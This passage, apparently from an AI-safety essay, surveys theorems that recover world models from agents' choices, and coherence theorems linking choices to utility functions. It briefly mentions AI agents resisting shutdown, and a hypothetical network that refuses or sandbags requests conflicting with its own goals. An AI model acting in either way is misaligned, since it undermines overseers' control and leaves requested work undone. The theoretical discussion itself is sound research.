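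Richens and colleagues defend the word "contain" by comparing their method with *probing*, the technique behind Li and colleagues' test for a world model. Probing also relies on showing that some procedure can recover the model. But a probe is a simple function that reads a network's activations, and researchers fit it to each network using known facts about the world, so it can be unclear whether the model was in the network, in the probe or in both together. The extraction algorithm is the same for all agents and environments, and its only input is the agent's policy. It has no built-in information about aisles or robots, so any such information in its output must come from the agent.

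This explains well where the information comes from, but it is less convincing on whether the agent has a model. A table of the distances between a country's towns determines a map of them, apart from its orientation and whether it is mirror-reversed. A geometer who has never heard of the country can draw the map from the table, so all the geographical information must have been in the table. But the geometer still had to work out the map, and a driver with only the table couldn't see which towns lie along the coast. Similarly, the investigator in the warehouse designs the goals, varies the threshold and knows how to convert a switching point into a probability.

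This contribution matters a great deal by Li and colleagues' standard. They insist on a simple function because we might learn little about the network from the success of an extremely complex one. Their objection to the tic-tac-toe table also applies here, since an enormous table listing the right first action for every goal would pass the extraction test perfectly without making any predictions when used.

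Cifuentes notes that no physical system could store a table with a separate answer for each goal, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. For the goals in the proof, though, an agent could instead store one switching point for each transition. A list of switching points is a list of transition probabilities in different units, and most people would call that a model. This makes it plausible that a compact agent stores something like a model, but this depends on the agent being compact, which the theorem doesn't assume.

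Richens and colleagues also argue that the model must be encoded in the activations of any sufficiently capable agent, since the policy is a function of the activations. But the extraction combines the agent's responses to many separate goals, and while a network responds to a goal about one aisle, its activations need to carry only what matters for that aisle. The complete model may be spread across the network's weights, the fixed numbers set by training, without being active all at once, so someone inspecting the activations during a single task might find only a small piece of it.

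Richens and colleagues write that the theorem proves that a world model exists in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)", and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. They also distinguish the true dynamics, which their algorithm recovers, from the agent's own beliefs about the world. If an agent mistakenly believed that robots get through the aisle half the time, and chose consistently with that belief, the algorithm would return 0.5. But we can interpret this number as the agent's belief only if we already assume that the agent has a world model.

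### The goals come from outside

The theorem supports the second step of the argument from good performance to goals, that high performance requires information about the environment. It can't support the fourth step, that the model serves a goal of the system's own, because goals are among its assumptions. Richens and colleagues present their result as completing a set of three. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a world model. Their algorithm derives the world model from a policy and the goals it was given, so an investigator has to know those goals first.

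The theorem assumes that the agent is behaviourally goal-directed towards whatever goal it receives. It pursues at most 30 arrivals if asked for that, and more than 30 if asked for the opposite. The theorem doesn't constrain what the agent does when it receives no request. The agent might stand still, carry on with the last task or pursue some project of its own, and the same world model would be compatible with all three.

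The competence assumption fits most naturally an agent that has no strong preferences about which requests it receives. Suppose the warehouse network strongly preferred to keep the aisles clear. If it were asked to cause a jam, it might refuse or do the job badly, and its regret on that goal would be high. An agent with goals of its own can still satisfy the assumption, perhaps because its goals don't conflict with any of the requests or because it has some other reason to comply. But low regret on every goal, including pairs of opposite ones, would give an investigator no evidence of a goal that overrides the requests.

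We can know an agent's world model without knowing what the agent will do with it. The two rain gamblers, for example, had matching memories, although one was trying to lose. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal.

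## What survives under weaker assumptions about the agent and its world

The recovery theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes an unusual agent, one that always sees the exact state of its environment, never acts at random, and comes within a fixed fraction of the best possible result on every goal up to some depth. The agents in their own experiment failed the last condition. Other theorems each drop one or two of these assumptions and still recover something, but the resulting guarantee is sometimes nearly empty.

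### Low regret on average

For each question, the investigator has the warehouse network choose between a green light, which means that at most *k* of 100 robots get through an aisle, and a red light, which means that more than *k* do. Nayebi requires only that the network's regret on these questions is low on average across every transition and every value of *k*. The network may do very badly on some questions, and it may choose its light at random.

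A random agent has no definite switching point, so the investigator adds up its probabilities of choosing red over all values of *k*. If the true probability of getting through is 0.3, a perfect agent chooses red for every *k* from 0 to 29, for a total of 30. She subtracts a small correction of ½ and divides by 100 to get 0.295. An agent whose choices vary near the switching point gives roughly the same total.

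Nayebi's lemma on bad bets shows that an agent with low regret seldom picks the wrong light when one alternative is much more likely than the other. The lemma puts almost no limit on errors when the question is close, so the proof assumes that the agent gets every close question wrong. Few questions are close, and with a margin of γ = 0.25, only the six values of *k* from 27 to 32 count as close in this example, although the general inequality in the proof allows for about 18.

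If the average regret is *r* and each question involves *n* tries, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

*t*/√*n* + *r*/*c* + a term of order 1/*n*

where *t* = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and *c* = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). For γ = 0.25, *t* is 1.73 and *c* is 2/3. An agent with an average regret of 0.02 then has an error bound of about 0.17 + 0.03 = 0.20 at 100 tries, and about 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05 at 10,000 tries. (The last term adds up to 0.035 at 100 tries and almost nothing at 10,000.) Nayebi calls *n* the goal depth, but by Richens and colleagues' count 100 tries already need a depth of 201. At any depth that a real task is likely to have, this is a weak guarantee.

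The bound *r*/*c* can also never fall below the average regret *r*, because *c* is always below 1. It does not change as goals get deeper, whereas Richens and colleagues' bound goes to zero.

In a large environment this floor makes the bound useless. For each state and action, the probabilities of all the next states add up to 1, so with 50 states they average 0.02. Estimating zero for every transition would then give an average error of 0.02, which is better than the bound guarantees at any depth. An agent that always chose "at most *k*" would go wrong only when *k* was below the typical number of successes, and its average regret would be at most about 0.02. So in an environment with 50 or more states, an average regret of 0.02 doesn't rule out an agent that gives the same answer to every question. To avoid this, the regret must be small compared with one divided by the number of states,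 or the evaluation must give more weight to transitions that happen often.

### Agents that act at random

Cifuentes still requires competence on every goal but lets the agent randomise. The theorem then requires the regret limit δ to be below ½. An agent that chooses its light by tossing a coin, and then carries out the tries, succeeds with probability ½ whatever *k* is. Since the best achievable probability is at most 1, this agent's regret never exceeds ½ on these questions, even though it knows nothing about the aisle.

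When δ is below ½, the investigator can look for the value of *k* at which the agent begins to favour green. With 100 tries, a true probability of 0.3 and δ = 0.2, Cifuentes's bound on the error is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for a deterministic agent. Cifuentes finds it natural that randomness weakens the result and draws an analogy with testing whether a number is prime, where a well-known randomised test relies on simple facts about remainders but the efficient deterministic test needs deeper mathematics.

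### Agents that cannot see the state

Cifuentes also proves that recovery still works if the agent doesn't observe the state. For example, a warehouse network with no cameras or sensors receives the same signal whatever happens. If it is competent at the investigator's goals, its choice of light still reveals how often robots get through the aisle. The network can send 100 robots down the aisle without detecting that it has done so, because the goals refer to the real state of the warehouse and an agent that wanders at random eventually completes the tries.

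Acting at random can even be necessary. In one of Cifuentes's examples, two states look identical but require different actions for the agent to reach its destination. A policy that always takes the same action after the same observation never arrives, while one that chooses at random is certain to arrive eventually.

Cifuentes admits that the result is counterintuitive, since the agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. The theorem leaves open how a blind network could become competent. The network could never learn the probability from its own observations, although a training process that monitored the warehouse might reward the right choices. The result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, because a network that always receives the same signal could be perfect at all such goals without encoding anything about the aisles. Cifuentes adds that a penalty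 for taking too long might also make the theorem false, because random movement would no longer be the best policy.

Nayebi's theorems for this case are about recovering the agent's predictions of its own observations rather than hidden states. The even-odds bets used in his memory theorem are not enough for this, since a perfect agent bets the same way whether the likelier outcome has a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi proves that in some environments even the agent's answers to every possible test do not determine the probabilities.

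To recover the probabilities, the investigator offers the agent a choice between betting on the test and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. She repeats this with *K* evenly spaced chances. Her estimate is the share of choices in which the agent bets on the test. Nayebi proves that the average squared error is at most 2*r* + 1/(4*K*²), where *r* is again the average regret. With ten lotteries and a regret of 0.02, this bound allows a typical error of about 0.21, and using 100 lotteries only reduces it to 0.20.

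An agent can have low average regret even when its probabilities are noticeably wrong, so this weakness isn't just an artefact of the proof. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.9 and an agent puts it at 0.7. Offered a bet on rain or a lottery, it chooses wrongly only if the lottery's chance of winning lies between those numbers, where the two options are almost equally good. Its average regret is therefore only about 0.022. Getting a typical error of 0.05 from Nayebi's bound requires an average regret of roughly 0.001.

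The investigator also has to repeat the procedure for each test and each history. Nayebi shows how to recover a general rule instead, if the probabilities of a finite list of core tests linearly determine those of all other tests. Each action-observation pair then has a matrix that converts the core predictions into predictions for longer tests beginning with that pair. The investigator can solve for these matrices by questioning the agent after enough different histories. Nayebi expects this to be practical mainly in restricted, resettable workflows.

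### Competence in some places only

A real agent may know the main aisles of the warehouse well and the loading dock hardly at all. An average hides this difference, so Lu and colleagues examine one transition at a time. They prove that if the agent does well on a short list of goals about a single transition, that transition's probability can be recovered from its choices, however badly it does elsewhere.

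Their questions offer a choice between exactly *r* successes in *n* tries and exactly *r* + 1. The two are equally likely when the true probability *p* is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1). With *p* = 0.3 and 100 tries, a perfect agent prefers the larger number up to *r* = 29 and the smaller number from *r* = 30. The investigator adds ½ to 30, divides by 101, and gets 0.302. If the agent's regret on each of these questions is at most δ, and δ is below ½, the error is at most

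1/(2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ*p*(1 − *p*)/(1 − 2δ)

For δ = 0.01 the bound is about 0.007, while Richens and colleagues' formula gives 0.046 for the same number of tries. But the second term of the bound does not shrink as *n* grows. At δ = 0.1 the bound is 0.032, and most of that would remain no matter how many tries the questions involved.

Using this result requires knowing which transitions the agent handles well. Lu and colleagues' algorithm determines this by checking whether the *true* probability falls in the range that the agent's choices imply, so whoever runs it must already know the true probability, perhaps from a simulator or past records. The certificate could be useful for auditing an agent, since it compares the agent's implied probability with the true one, but it can't reveal an unknown environment, and Lu and colleagues say that this is not its purpose.

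Lu and colleagues also argue that an agent's policy alone cannot establish what its environment is like where the agent performs badly. If a network chooses as though robots got through the aisle half the time, it might be competent in a warehouse where they do or incompetent in one where they don't. They state as a theorem that for any set of goals on which an agent does badly, one can construct a false world model in which the same policy does well. Their proof shows only that any such model must differ from the true one by at least a certain amount, not that such a model always exists. Sometimes none does. For example, an agent that is asked to immediately turn on the green light and turns on the red one instead would fail in any world. The more limited claim still shows that it is unsafe to recover a model without knowing whether the agent is competent.

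In a test using a 625-cell maze, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at transitions that had passed their check, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. Like Richens and colleagues, they had built their agent to plan with an explicit model, so the test shows only that the check can find the reliable parts of such a model.

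### Fewer goals, or only one

The goals in Richens and colleagues' main proof combine an enormous number of alternatives. Cifuentes shows that goals with two alternatives are enough, such as achieving either *r* successes in a row or 100 failures in a row. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.3, an optimal agent chooses the successes up to *r* = 29 and the failures from *r* = 30. From this switch, an investigator can infer that *p* lies between 0.297 and 0.302, and in general the error shrinks like (log *n*)/*n*. These goals are simple to state, but near the switch both alternatives have a probability below one in a quadrillion, and the agent must still judge correctly which is likelier.

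Harwood and colleagues assume only a single goal, maximising one reward function over states. As the last section described, an optimal policy then carries exactly *S* log₂ *A* bits about an environment with *S* states and *A* actions, or about 46 bits for 20 states and 5 actions. That figure requires every policy to be equally likely to be the best, which they prove by symmetry. If the effects of two actions are swapped in one state of an environment, the new best policy is the old one with those two actions swapped in that state. If all environments are equally likely at first, every policy therefore has the same chance of being best, and ties have probability zero.

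The result holds for any reward function that doesn't score all states equally. It also holds whether the agent discounts future rewards, adds them up over a fixed period or averages them over the long run, though if the period is a single step, every state must be a possible starting point. The observer's initial probabilities don't have to be uniform, provided they treat all actions alike. No other initial probabilities could raise the total, because the number of policies to distinguish is limited.

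Even one bit about each of the transition function's 1,900 free probabilities would take 1,900 bits. The optimal policy for one reward function can contain at most about 46 bits, so an agent would need to be optimal for at least 41 reward functions before its policies together could contain that much information.

The calculation also applies to a constant regulator. If the best policy is to do nothing in every state, its actions carry no information about the current state. The policy still carries the same 46 bits about the transition function as any other optimal policy, because doing nothing would be a mistake in many other environments. But an observer can extract those bits only by knowing that the policy is optimal. A doorstop that happened to be in the right place would carry them too, so they are weak evidence of anything we would normally call knowledge.

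Harwood and colleagues assume that the agent sees the state, has no memory, never randomises and is exactly optimal. They leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy carries.

### New environments instead of new goals

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) also considers a single goal, but the agent has to keep pursuing it well when the environment changes. The agent makes one decision based on what it observes, and the decision affects its score but not the environment. Classifying an image and sorting patients by risk are both tasks of this kind.

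The changes are *local interventions*, which alter a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. An intervention might fix a variable at one value, add a constant to it, or turn every "yes" into "no". A change may also be a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no practice in the new environment. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward whose patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. Without trial and error, the doctor can make good decisions there only by knowing how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

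Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments, the policies of an agent that is optimal under every such change determine a *causal model*, which is a graph of which variables directly affect which others, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The model covers every variable that influences the score, including those the agent never observes. If the agent has small regret, the errors in the probabilities are roughly proportional to the regret, and the graph may lack the weakest links. Conversely, a causal model is enough to work out good decisions after any of these changes.

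The proof again uses switching points. Suppose the alarm and the conveyor stoppage, which always begin together and either of which might cause the other, occur in 10% of hours. An agent that can see neither must decide whether to send a technician. Sending one gains 3 points if the conveyor has stopped and loses 1 point if it is running.

1. Somebody disconnects the alarm. If the alarm was what stopped the conveyor, the conveyor now never stops, and sending a technician has an expected gain of −1. If the stoppages came first, they still happen 10% of the time, and the expected gain is −0.6. The agent should stay put in both cases, so its decision doesn't reveal the cause.
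2. The investigator therefore uses a mixture. With probability *q* somebody only disconnects the alarm, and with probability 1 − *q* they also stop the conveyor by hand, which makes sending a technician worth 3 points.
3. She raises *q* from 0 until the agent no longer sends a technician. An optimal agent switches at *q* = 0.75 if the alarm stops the conveyor, and at *q* = 0.83 if the stoppage sets off the alarm.

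As the last section explained, a transition function is not enough to determine which of two variables causes the other. Nayebi points out that if choosing an action amounts to intervening from outside, the function still has some causal content, because it gives the effects of the agent's own interventions.

Neither kind of model is enough to answer *counterfactual* questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Nayebi proves this with two models of a coin toss. In a close warehouse equivalent, a robot can go left or right, and each way is clear half the time. In one warehouse, both ways are always clear or blocked together. In another, exactly one of them is clear at any time. If a robot goes left and gets through, it would also have got through on the right in the first warehouse, but not in the second. But each robot can go only one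 way, and its chance of getting through is always ½. If each robot's situation is independent of the others', every policy does equally well in both warehouses, so selection for performance can't favour an agent that knows which one it is in. The main exception is a fully deterministic environment, where the transition function is enough to answer such questions.

Richens and Everitt describe their theorem as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. They rule out the constant regulator by assuming that some change in the environment would change the best decision. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with every local intervention on every relevant variable, which no existing system is likely to do. They expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have a less complete causal model. The theorem does not cover agents whose actions affect their environment, such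 as the warehouse network, although they think it will extend to them.

If the data are therefore equally consistent with the alarm stopping the conveyor and with the stoppage setting off the alarm, no training method that uses those data alone can guarantee an agent that copes with both possibilities. A guarantee would require adding data from a changed environment or building in an assumption about the cause.

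| What the theorem assumes | Result | What an investigator can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded regret on every goal up to some depth, full observation, no randomness | Richens and colleagues | The transition function, with an error that vanishes as depth grows |
| Low average regret, randomness allowed | Nayebi | The transition function, with an average error bound that never falls below the average regret |
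| Regret below ½ on every goal, randomness allowed, state possibly hidden | Cifuentes | The transition function, if the goals refer to the true state |
| Low average regret on even-odds bets, state hidden | Nayebi | Usually only which observations are likelier |
| Low average regret on bets against many lotteries, state hidden | Nayebi | The probabilities of future observations |
| Low regret on goals about one transition | Lu and colleagues | That transition's probability, after a check against the true value |
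| Optimality for one reward function | Harwood and colleagues | *S* log₂ *A* bits about the transition function |
| Low regret for one goal under all local interventions | Richens and Everitt | An approximate causal model, without counterfactuals |

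## Coherence theorems and the step from choices to utilities

The recovery theorem of Richens and colleagues derives a world model from an agent's choices, given its goals. Coherence theorems also start from choices but derive a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes that the agent acts as if it were maximising. People therefore cite them more than any other results for step 4 of the argument from good performance to goals, the claim that the model serves a goal of the system's own. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, summarise the usual reading as the claim that a system either maximises some utility function or throws away resources. If selection removes the systems that throw away resources, only utility maximisers should remain.

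### Two theorems

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known coherence theorem. It concerns *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each outcome, such as a 90% chance that a parcel arrives on time and a 10% chance that it goes missing. The theorem has four axioms.

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent likes at least one at least as much as the other.
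- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, then it prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* that represents them. This means that if one lottery gives each outcome *x* the probability *p*(*x*) and another gives it *q*(*x*), the agent likes the first at least as much as the second exactly when

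Σ *p*(*x*)*u*(*x*) ≥ Σ *q*(*x*)*u*(*x*)

An investigator can find the utilities from switching points, much as she found transition probabilities. She gives "on time" a utility of 1 and "missing" a utility of 0, which only sets the scale. Then she offers the warehouse network a choice between a parcel certain to arrive late and a gamble between "on time" and "missing". If the network switches to the gamble when the chance of "on time" reaches 0.7, the utility of "late" is 0.7. Continuity guarantees that a switching point exists. Independence lets her replace "late" with the equivalent gamble wherever it occurs, which is why probabilities multiply utilities in the formula.

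The probabilities in these lotteries are part of the set-up. Wentworth (2021), in a discussion of *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, points out that they needn't be the agent's own. The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, derives probabilities instead. An agent makes an observation and acts without knowing which of several circumstances *s* it is in. Let *V*(*s*,*d*) be the expected score of policy *d* in circumstance *s*. A policy is *dominated* if another does at least as well in every circumstance and better in at least one. If there are finitely many options and the agent may randomise, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises

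Σ *w*(*s*)*V*(*s*,*d*)

for some positive weights *w*(*s*) that add up to 1.

Suppose aisle 4 may be jammed or clear. Sending a full repair crew scores 8 if it is jammed and 2 if it is clear. Sending nobody scores 2 if it is jammed and 8 if it is clear, and sending half a crew scores 4 either way. Tossing a coin between a full crew and nobody scores 5 on average whether the aisle is jammed or clear, so it dominates sending half a crew. There are also no weights on the two circumstances that make the half crew the best choice. If a jam has weight *w* and a clear aisle has weight 1 − *w*, the full crew scores 2 + 6*w* and nobody scores 8 − 6*w*. At least one of these is always 5 or more, while the half crew scores 4.

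The weights combine how likely a circumstance is with how much it matters, so they are not simply the agent's beliefs. If the odds of a jam fell from 2:1 to 1:1 and every score in a jam counted double, the same policies would still be best. The theorem also takes the score *V* as given. Thornley (2023) notes in *There are no coherence theorems* that it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

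### Money pumps and what selection removes

A *money pump* is supposed to show why agents should satisfy the axioms. Suppose the warehouse network also leases delivery vans. It prefers red vans to blue ones, blue to green, and green to red, and it will pay $10 to swap for a van it prefers. It starts with a green van. A dealer offers it a blue one, then a red one, then a green one, and it accepts each time. It ends up with the van it started with and $30 less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle.

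A network that ranked the colours consistently would pay for at most two swaps and then stop. If the company keeps whichever version of the network costs less to run, the cycle should disappear. There are similar arguments for the other axioms, and together they suggest that selection leaves only agents that maximise expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is an influential defence of the link between avoiding such losses and maximising expected utility. Thornley traces this link to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

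But selection can only act on losses that occur. The network loses out only if somebody knows its preferences, owns the right vans and wants to exploit it. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have cyclic preferences even if every director is consistent. If three directors rank three plans as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Many successful firms have such boards, presumably because dealers who could exploit the cycle are rare or because voting has other benefits.

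The money pump for Continuity doesn't even produce a certain loss. It shows only that some agents who violate the axiom would pay a fixed price, say a penny, to avoid a risk, no matter how small the risk became. That may be unwise, but an agent that considers some outcome infinitely bad could do it deliberately.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

An agent's preferences can be incomplete even if it always chooses something when it has to. Thornley distinguishes two ways of lacking a preference. Someone who is *indifferent* between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But someone with a *preferential gap* between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg. No utility function can represent this gap, because the album would need the same utility as the egg alone and as the egg with the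 dollar, even though the egg with the dollar is better than the egg alone.

Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− and has no preference between B and either of them. It owns A and knows that it can swap A for B and then B for A−. Its preferences allow each swap, but if it makes both, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A, so it has followed a dominated strategy.

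Nothing in its preferences requires them either. The agent can avoid the loss by never settling for something worse than an option it has already turned down. It turns down A when it swaps A for B, so it then refuses A− and keeps the album. This is no sacrifice because it doesn't prefer A− to B.

Thornley shows that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its later options and choices. Suppose an agent gives up A to reach a choice between B and C. The policy could force it to act against its preferences only if it excluded B for being worse than A and left C, which is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. Both options would be worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead wouldn't have given up A.

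The agent needs a memory for this, because its response to the same offer depends on its past. If it had inherited the album and never owned A, it could freely swap the album for the egg alone.

Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following dominated strategies. Dominated strategies don't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and the complete class theorem assumes Completeness. *Dutch book* arguments, which show that people with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that are certain to lose, constrain beliefs, not preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has constructed money pumps for the other axioms, but those also assume Completeness.

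In the comments on Thornley's essay, the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah replies that every theorem has assumptions, and that an English summary can't list them all. He also proves a small coherence theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving between any two states of the world, and no round trip makes it pay more than it receives. If it would pay to move from the first state to the second and from the second to the third, it must demand money to move from the third back to the first. Thornley accepts the proof but points out that it only rules out cycles. The theorem also assumes Completeness, since the agent has a price for every move. Shah agrees that there is no coherence theorem in Thornley's sense, so they disagree mainly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim more precisely and proves that it is false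 in general.

A selection process that punishes guaranteed losses will remove the network that keeps paying to trade vans in a cycle. But it does not select against an agent that has gaps in its preferences and remembers which options it turned down, because that agent can avoid such losses.

### Committees and contracts

An agent with gaps in its preferences may still have goals, but more than one. Wentworth had earlier suggested describing such an agent as a committee of *subagents*, each with its own utility function, which accepts a trade only if no member objects. In the example of the egg and the album, one member could rank the options A, A−, B and the other B, A, A−. They agree that A is better than A− and disagree about the other two pairs, so the committee has exactly the preferences in the example. With finitely many outcomes, some such committee can reproduce any transitive strict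 preferences. Similarly, in statistics, Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (2006) represents preferences that satisfy the other usual axioms but not Completeness with a set of expected utilities instead of one.

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such committees would last. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. John gives anchovy a utility of 1, mushroom 2 and pepperoni 3. David gives mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their vetoes can keep them from getting it.

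Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and they receive one offer, equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. They could sign a contract in advance that gives up both vetoes.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With vetoes | 25% | 25% | 50% | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| With the contract | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 2.50 |

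The contract leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and replaces every remaining mushroom pizza with pepperoni, so both members gain. If three offers in four were pepperoni, David would lose too much anchovy. They could fix this by drawing a random number when they sign, so that David gives up his veto with probability one in three. The chance of anchovy would then stay at 50%, and both would gain again.

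After the contract, the committee behaves as if it had a single utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that gaps of this kind are unstable, because an agent that can make commitments has an incentive to fill them. They also list weaknesses. The members ignore the future when they vote on a trade but consider it when they sign the contract, and the argument requires them to expect the same offers. Wentworth and Lorell respond to the first problem by suggesting that evolution or training could replace the contract by shaping the preferences of agents that don't plan ahead.

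A committee that plans ahead may not need a contract. If it knows that pepperoni will be available after anchovy, it can accept anchovy as a step towards pepperoni. Real agents seldom know which offers are coming, but an agent that assigns probabilities to later offers can treat "accept anchovy now" as a lottery over where it will end up, and compare that lottery with its alternatives.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this idea into a theorem. His agent considers whole plans, discards those that are worse than another available plan, and picks arbitrarily among the rest. As it proceeds, it avoids any continuation worse than an option it had earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent never follows a dominated plan, even under uncertainty, though its preferences remain incomplete. He also considers an agent that meets choices it had never imagined. If no new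 options appear, none of the gaps in its preferences close. If new options appear, the number of options that the agent can't compare with one another limits how far the gaps can close.

A commenter on Petersen's post objects that this completes the agent's preferences entirely at the first step. Once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as if it had always preferred that plan. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't decide between hay and water. When the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but going to the water was equally permissible when it set off. Whether this counts as having complete preferences depends on whether we care about what the agent did or what it might have done. An observer who sees only one walk can't tell the undecided mule from one that prefers hay.

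Training may fill gaps in a network's preferences for a simpler reason. It usually scores each attempt with a single number, so one of two outcomes will normally score higher, and a network that sometimes chooses the other does worse. Any preference the network acquires this way comes from the score, not from a bargain among its existing goals. Thornley proposes that developers create certain gaps on purpose, to help build agents that don't resist shutdown.

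### Utilities over whole histories

Even if selection produced expected-utility maximisers, this might tell us almost nothing about them. Shah argued in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't imply having goals.

His construction is short. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the agent's next action. Define

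*U*(*h*,*a*) = 1 if the agent's policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

and add up these scores over a fixed number of steps. The agent's actual policy earns 1 at every step, and no policy can earn more. This also works for a robot that does nothing but twitch, and for the network that pays for vans in circles. When outcomes are whole histories, "a green van on Monday" and "a green van on Thursday after three swaps" are different outcomes. The network never returns to the same one, so it has no cycle.

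A policy table filled in by tossing coins passes just as easily, because *U* gives a point for whatever action the table lists in each situation. The policy earns the maximum whatever the environment does, so it maximises expected utility under any beliefs we assign to it. If the policy instead tosses new coins each time it acts, we can give every outcome the same utility, which makes every choice optimal under any beliefs. The representation succeeds because it has a separate adjustable number for every choice to be explained.

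Restricting the utilities changes this. Suppose an agent chooses between every pair of ten outcomes, and its utility may depend only on the outcome. There are 45 pairs, so coin tosses could produce 2⁴⁵ patterns of choice. Only 10! of these patterns, about one in ten million, fit a ranking. If an agent's choices fit a ranking, this is strong evidence that they aren't random. But restricting utility to these ten outcomes is an assumption about what the agent responds to, and the theorem doesn't supply it.

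Wentworth makes a related complaint about how people apply these theorems. The theorems establish utilities only for outcomes the agent can bet on, but economists and AI researchers routinely use utilities over complete states of the world. He wants a theorem showing that a bacterium approximately maximises expected utility in some sense that a rock does not.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that it misses an important connection, which is that a system will tend to look goal-directed when it is actually useful to model it as a utility maximiser. Shah's *U* is useless in this sense, because we can't write *U* down without already knowing the policy. This moves the argument close to Dennett's test of whether attributing goals improves our predictions, which each system has to pass individually.

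Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects to Shah on different grounds, arguing that an observer may be able to rationalise a system's behaviour without the system being coherent. If the network cares about vans and money, it loses something it values through its swaps and so has a reason to change, but if it simply enjoys swapping, it has no such reason. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes coherence as a pressure on entities that have preferences, though perhaps a very weak one. On this view, the argument shows how goals might become more consistent, but only in an agent that already has some.

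Another possible reply appeals to training. A company that scores its network on delivered orders will probably not end up with one that values swapping vans for its own sake. This argument is reasonable, and Shah himself thinks there are plausible arguments that AI systems will be goal-directed. But this one relies on what developers reward, and the coherence theorems contribute little to it.

### When the utility describes the filter

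Sometimes a utility function is restricted and informative but tells us more about the selection process than about the agent. The *Kelly criterion*, a rule for sizing bets named after the physicist John Kelly, provides a clear example. Suppose many traders start with $1 each and bet repeatedly at even money, winning 60% of the time. Each trader always stakes the same fraction *f* of her wealth, so a win multiplies it by 1 + *f* and a loss by 1 − *f*. In the long run, her wealth grows at the rate

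*g*(*f*) = 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*)

The derivative, 0.6/(1 + *f*) − 0.4/(1 − *f*), is zero at *f* = 0.2, where the growth rate is about 2% per bet. The last column of the table gives the wealth of a trader who wins exactly 600 of 1,000 bets.

| Stake | Average gain per bet | Long-run growth per bet | Wealth after 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $3.4 million |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | $560 million |
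| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | 9 cents |
| 100% | 20% | ruin | nothing |

Coherence doesn't guarantee survival. If each dollar a trader stakes returns $1.20 on average, and she wants to maximise her expected wealth, she should stake everything every time. She satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and nobody can money-pump her, but she is almost certain to go broke.

The growth rate *g*(*f*) is also the expected change in the logarithm of wealth, so the traders who do best in the long run act as if they valued log wealth, even though they may not. One might be following her employer's rule, and another might have picked 20% at random and never changed it. If all the traders had picked their stakes at random, the richest after enough bets would still be those whose stakes were close to 20%, and an economist who studied them would infer a logarithmic utility function.

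That function depends on how the filter works. Suppose each trader received a new dollar before every bet and put whatever she had afterwards in a box. The fullest boxes would belong to traders who staked the whole dollar, and the economist would infer that they valued money linearly.

The number of bets also affects which strategy is favoured. Among a million traders who stake everything on each bet, about 37 should still be solvent after 20 bets, with just over $1 million each. Together they have about $38 million, while a million traders who stake 20% have only about $2.2 million between them, so a process that rewarded total wealth after 20 bets would favour staking everything. After 50 bets, almost certainly none of the traders who staked everything would still be solvent.

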